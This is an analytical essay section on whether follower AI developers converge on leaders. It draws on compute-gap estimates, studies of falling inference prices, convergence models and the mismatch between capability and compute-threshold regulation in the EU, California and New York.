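### Whether the gap will grow

Epoch AI guesses that the compute gap between American and Chinese developers had changed little by April 2026, which would explain why the capability gap had not grown much either. It thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow over the following two or three years, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while export controls and slow domestic production hold China back. Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, has said that the gap in AI between the two countries may be widening. Rented chips, smuggling or a successful Chinese chip industry could still narrow the compute gap.

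Leaders may also use their own models to speed up research. If AI takes over more of that work, a developer with ten times as many chips as a rival can run far more AI researchers, and its lead in capability could grow even if the ratio of compute between them stayed the same.

The usual lag measures how long ago the leaders reached the follower's present level. But scaling01 expects the follower to take longer than that to reach the leaders' present level. If past rates continue, Moonshot and Z.ai should match Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model launched in April 2026, nearly nine months after its launch. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gives 11 months. These forecasts came out before OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September.

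Published estimates of the lag also exclude any models that leaders keep to themselves, so a developer that holds back its strongest model looks easier to catch than it is. Holding the model back also keeps followers from training on its outputs. They would then have to rely more on their own inventions and reinforcement learning, which need the compute they lack.

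## Where capabilities end up once they are cheap

The first developer to reach a new capability can charge a high price for it only until other models match it. The price then falls quickly, and people with little money can use a capability that only a few companies could offer before. Any advantage the leaders keep after that depends on the cost of running models as well as training them.

### The falling price of a fixed score

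Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it cost to run whole benchmarks. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged for that model, which they found on archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × t + ε

The score is in log-odds and t is time, so β₂ measures how fast the cost of reaching a fixed score changes. The main analysis leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer looking for the best value on that test would not choose it.

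| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4–11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3–25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7–32.2 | – | – |

Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition keeps the price close to the cost of the chips. Gundlach and colleagues remove the effect of cheaper hardware and attribute the remaining threefold fall in price to better algorithms, which they define to include better data and distillation. That matches the standard estimate for training. The threefold figure is much less certain, though, because it rests on 13 prices and its uncertainty interval includes the possibility of no fall.

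The best deals also improved faster than the average one. Across all 72 prices for open-weight models on GPQA, the cost of a given score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Prices fell fastest for high scores, dropping 31-fold a year in the top band of GPQA scores compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

Earlier estimates were much higher. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. For GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. But newer models often write far more tokens per answer. If the price per token falls 40-fold but a model writes eight times as many tokens, an answer becomes only five times cheaper. The earlier study also included 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and covered far fewer models per test.

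Epoch AI now also prefers a lower figure. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), it puts the fall in cost at very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year and warns that its older estimate was probably vulnerable to models tuned for the tests. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year.

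Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because record-setting models were larger and reasoned for longer. Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore came from spending more on each question. Among models that scored well for their price on GPQA, scores rose by 1.30 in log-odds a year, but by only 0.68 when Gundlach and colleagues held cost fixed. The difference was smaller in mathematics and software.

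### Running a model on a gaming computer

A capability becomes very hard to restrict or charge for once it runs on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models small enough to fit on a single gaming chip were 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any kind. One such chip, Nvidia's RTX 5090, costs under $2,500. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG scored 74% on GPQA in July 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o1 seven months earlier.

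The real lag is probably longer, since developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. It may also have grown since 2025, because the best open-weight models have become much larger. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. At half a byte per parameter, LG's model takes up 16 gigabytes, while Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 and would need 44 of the chips. So people couldn't necessarily run the best open-weight models at home in early 2026, even though those models were on average only four months behind, according to Epoch AI.

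### Whether small developers converge on large ones

Researchers disagree about what cheaper training does to the leaders' advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect the leaders to stay ahead. They treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training compute:

performance = f(investment)

Better chips and algorithms raise f every year, which has two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given performance takes less money. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, for instance, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys better performance, which benefits large developers as well.

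Suppose a large developer, a mid-sized company and a hobbyist each keep their spending constant. As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches a given capability first, then the company, then the hobbyist. By the time the hobbyist has it, the large developer has moved on to something better.

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, that people can use only models they trained themselves, and that performance has no ceiling. They then relax these assumptions. Leaders get further ahead if they raise their spending faster than others or keep their methods secret, while releasing a model's parameters lets others catch up without paying for training. Followers also catch up if performance reaches a ceiling, as happened with handwritten digit recognition, where accuracy passed 99% in the early 2000s.

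Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models are subject to something similar. They compare a leader whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Using one version of Hoffmann's scaling law, the gap in next-token error is

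gap = 1,070 × (C_meek⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵ − C_leader⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵)

where C is effective compute. Both start with 10²⁰ FLOP, which gives these results:

| Years | Leader's spending relative to the meek developer's | Gap in error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader's advantage in spending keeps growing, because both developers approach the same minimum error and the leader has little left to gain. The timing depends heavily on the exponent, and with the one from Kaplan's earlier scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years. The last row is not a realistic forecast, since the leader's training run would cost about $110 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output. But the gap would still close if the leader stopped raising its spending.

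The gap closes faster for people who only want to run models. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed price per token buys a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. Under Hoffmann's recipe, training a model nine times larger takes 81 times as much compute, so users soon have access to the largest model.

A small difference in error can still matter a great deal in a contest, where the slightly better player may win nearly every time. The argument is also about predicting a fixed body of text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach models things that human text doesn't contain. This is a serious limitation because developers now rely on both.

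### Why the answer depends on the measure

Three of the same researchers later narrowed the claim. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, proved that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap always closes eventually, as long as the meek developer's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. If the measure has no limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log(compute)), which is extremely slow. (The second result also requires the measure to grow fairly smoothly.)

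The same models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose a task has n steps and a model fails each one with probability e. It completes the task with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so the longest task it can complete half the time has about 0.69/e steps. Now suppose a leader fails 0.1% of steps and a follower 1%, and both later cut their failure rates tenfold:

| | Leader | Follower | Gap |
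|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a ten-step task, before | 99.0% | 90.4% | 8.6 points |
| Success on a ten-step task, after | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.9 points |
| Longest task completed half the time, before | 693 steps | 69 steps | 624 steps |
| Longest task completed half the time, after | 6,931 steps | 693 steps | 6,238 steps |

Someone who needs ten-step tasks done would soon stop caring which model they used, but someone who wants to hand over a month-long project would care more than before. Chess programs show the same pattern. The strongest ones keep improving, but a program on a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so the improvements no longer matter to anyone who only wants to beat people.

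Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so models can converge on a benchmark whichever theory is right. This weakens the evidence in *Meek Models*, which found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were approaching the best score on MMLU-Pro. When the paper compared models by number of parameters instead of price, it found that the gap was constant or growing, and it called the data inconclusive.

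What customers pay for would be better evidence. If they stop paying extra for the newest model while the leaders' compute advantage is still growing, that would support convergence. If each new model lets them do valuable work that older ones can't, and they keep paying for it, that would support Pilz and colleagues. So far the second is closer to what has happened, at least in programming. Anthropic had to turn customers away in early 2026 even though open-weight models were cheaper and only months behind.

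Mertens and colleagues found that companies' own methods contributed about as much as methods shared across the field to reducing the compute major developers needed to reach a fixed score. Followers may therefore catch up more slowly than either basic model implies, since both theories start by assuming that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements. Fogelson and colleagues point out, though, that any lasting rate of shared progress is enough for performance to converge eventually when the measure has a limit.

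### The chips needed to run a copy

A developer that copies a model still needs chips to run it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. He estimates that the parameters of the top open-weight models take up around a terabyte. That would fill 13 H100s, so two standard eight-chip servers would be enough. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 per chip-hour, the two servers would cost about $44 an hour, or $380,000 a year. A small company could afford that and could serve many users at once with them.

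Running a large workforce of copies, however, takes a lot of compute. Kimi K3 needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so one copy writing 50 tokens a second needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s. If an H100 reaches 10% of its top speed when generating text, which is a guess, it can run about ten copies at $0.27 an hour each. A million copies would need 100,000 H100s and cost $2.4 billion a year. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 200 million copies if they did nothing else.

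Running one copy is cheap, but only the owners of very large data centres can run millions. Pilz and colleagues expect this to give large developers an advantage even where performance has reached a ceiling, since they can run more copies or faster ones. Demand can also grow faster than supply. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had been doubling roughly every month. The world's capacity to run agents took more than five months to double.

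### Ord's argument about inference costs

Even one copy of a model can be expensive to run if it needs long reasoning for each answer. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers. Users must then pay for more inference each time they want the benefit of that training, and developers can't spread this cost over many customers as they can the cost of training. If progress increasingly comes from longer reasoning, the best AI could remain expensive to use.

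Ord also thinks extra reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for extra inference. He compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first full reasoning model. A 100-fold increase in inference raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. A 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times the inference would take 10,000 (100²) times the reinforcement learning.

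Epoch AI agrees that new capabilities can be expensive to use but doubts that they stay that way, because developers can distil a model into a smaller one or train it to reason more briefly, and chips improve. If rebuilding a complicated web interface costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall in price would bring that to $500 after two years. Epoch AI also puts little weight on the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, the charts contain few points, and in another study a better method of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of a standard one.

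Epoch AI acknowledges that this reply has limits. Very small models may never make good general agents, and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so benchmarks may overstate the fall in cost.

Ord mostly describes what the newest capabilities cost, and Epoch AI describes how that cost later falls. We can combine the two using the rates in *The Price of Progress*. Suppose the cost of record performance rises a-fold a year and the cost of a fixed score falls b-fold. Then the cost of this year's record will take ln a/ln b years to fall to what last year's cost at its release. That is about six months if a is 3 and b is 10, and nearly two years if a is 18 and b is 5. So people who can wait will get each capability cheaply, but those who always want the best model will pay more each year.

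### Less time to earn back the spending

Falling prices also shorten the time a developer has to recover what it spent on a model. Suppose the developer must match the falling price of equivalent models, and customers buy the same number of answers each month. If the price falls g-fold a year, the developer's total revenue from the model equals what it would earn in 1/ln g years at the launch price. That is about seven and a half months if prices fall fivefold a year and about five months if they fall tenfold.

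A leading developer usually does better than this, because customers buy more when prices fall and its own serving costs fall too. It can also build its model into products that customers find hard to leave, such as office software, and keep those customers after rivals catch up. Chips last longer than models, so a developer that has rented them for five years can use them for several generations of models. The cost of the research behind a particular model is harder to recover, because the results lose value as others match them.

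Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that companies will struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. They have to keep building better models, which is expensive, or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' other software. Otherwise, they will be selling an old model at a falling price.

That works only while customers value further improvement. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if revenue stops growing fast enough to pay for larger training runs, the compute gap between leaders and followers may shrink. Followers would then catch up sooner but have fewer new discoveries to copy.

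### Rules based on training compute

Several governments use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. A since-revoked American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. California's law, in effect since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, also use 10²⁶. Both states count compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold, and place the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

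These thresholds don't line up well with capability:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | about 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Probably | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Probably not |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

GPT-5 was a better model than Grok 4 but probably falls below the compute threshold in the American states' laws. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 probably fall below it too, if Anthropic counts compute as the laws do. Anthropic would still be covered if any of its larger models exceeded it.

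Better algorithms make a fixed threshold less useful every year. At the rates of progress Barnett cites, 3-fold to 60-fold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about seven months to two years. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold to keep up, but it would gradually cover more developers, including small ones that are hard to monitor. If they want to cover only the most advanced models, they have to raise it instead.

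Distillation lets a developer reach a capability with even less compute of its own. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, according to the law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Legislators removed the clause in March 2026. It would have missed many distilled models anyway, since training one of those DeepSeek distilled from R1 took only a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

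The thresholds in the European rule and the revoked American order also leave out inference, although longer reasoning or repeated attempts can make a model more capable (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. That would be a better guide to what a model can do, but when training ends, a developer can't know how much inference users will run, especially if it releases the parameters.

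Training thresholds still identify the developers most likely to reach a dangerous capability first. That gives governments some time to test the capability and prepare defences before others have it. This lead may be short, since Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. According to Fogelson and colleagues, export controls on chips also delay a rival but don't permanently stop it from reaching a fixed level of ability.

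How much protection remains after that depends on the kind of harm. If one copy is enough, for example to guide a novice through making a weapon, an attacker needs only a few rented chips, so control over large data centres offers little protection. If the harm grows with the number of targets or the speed of the attack, the attacker also needs compute to run many copies. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because once one exists they would have to monitor even small clusters and could never be sure that every copy had been deleted.
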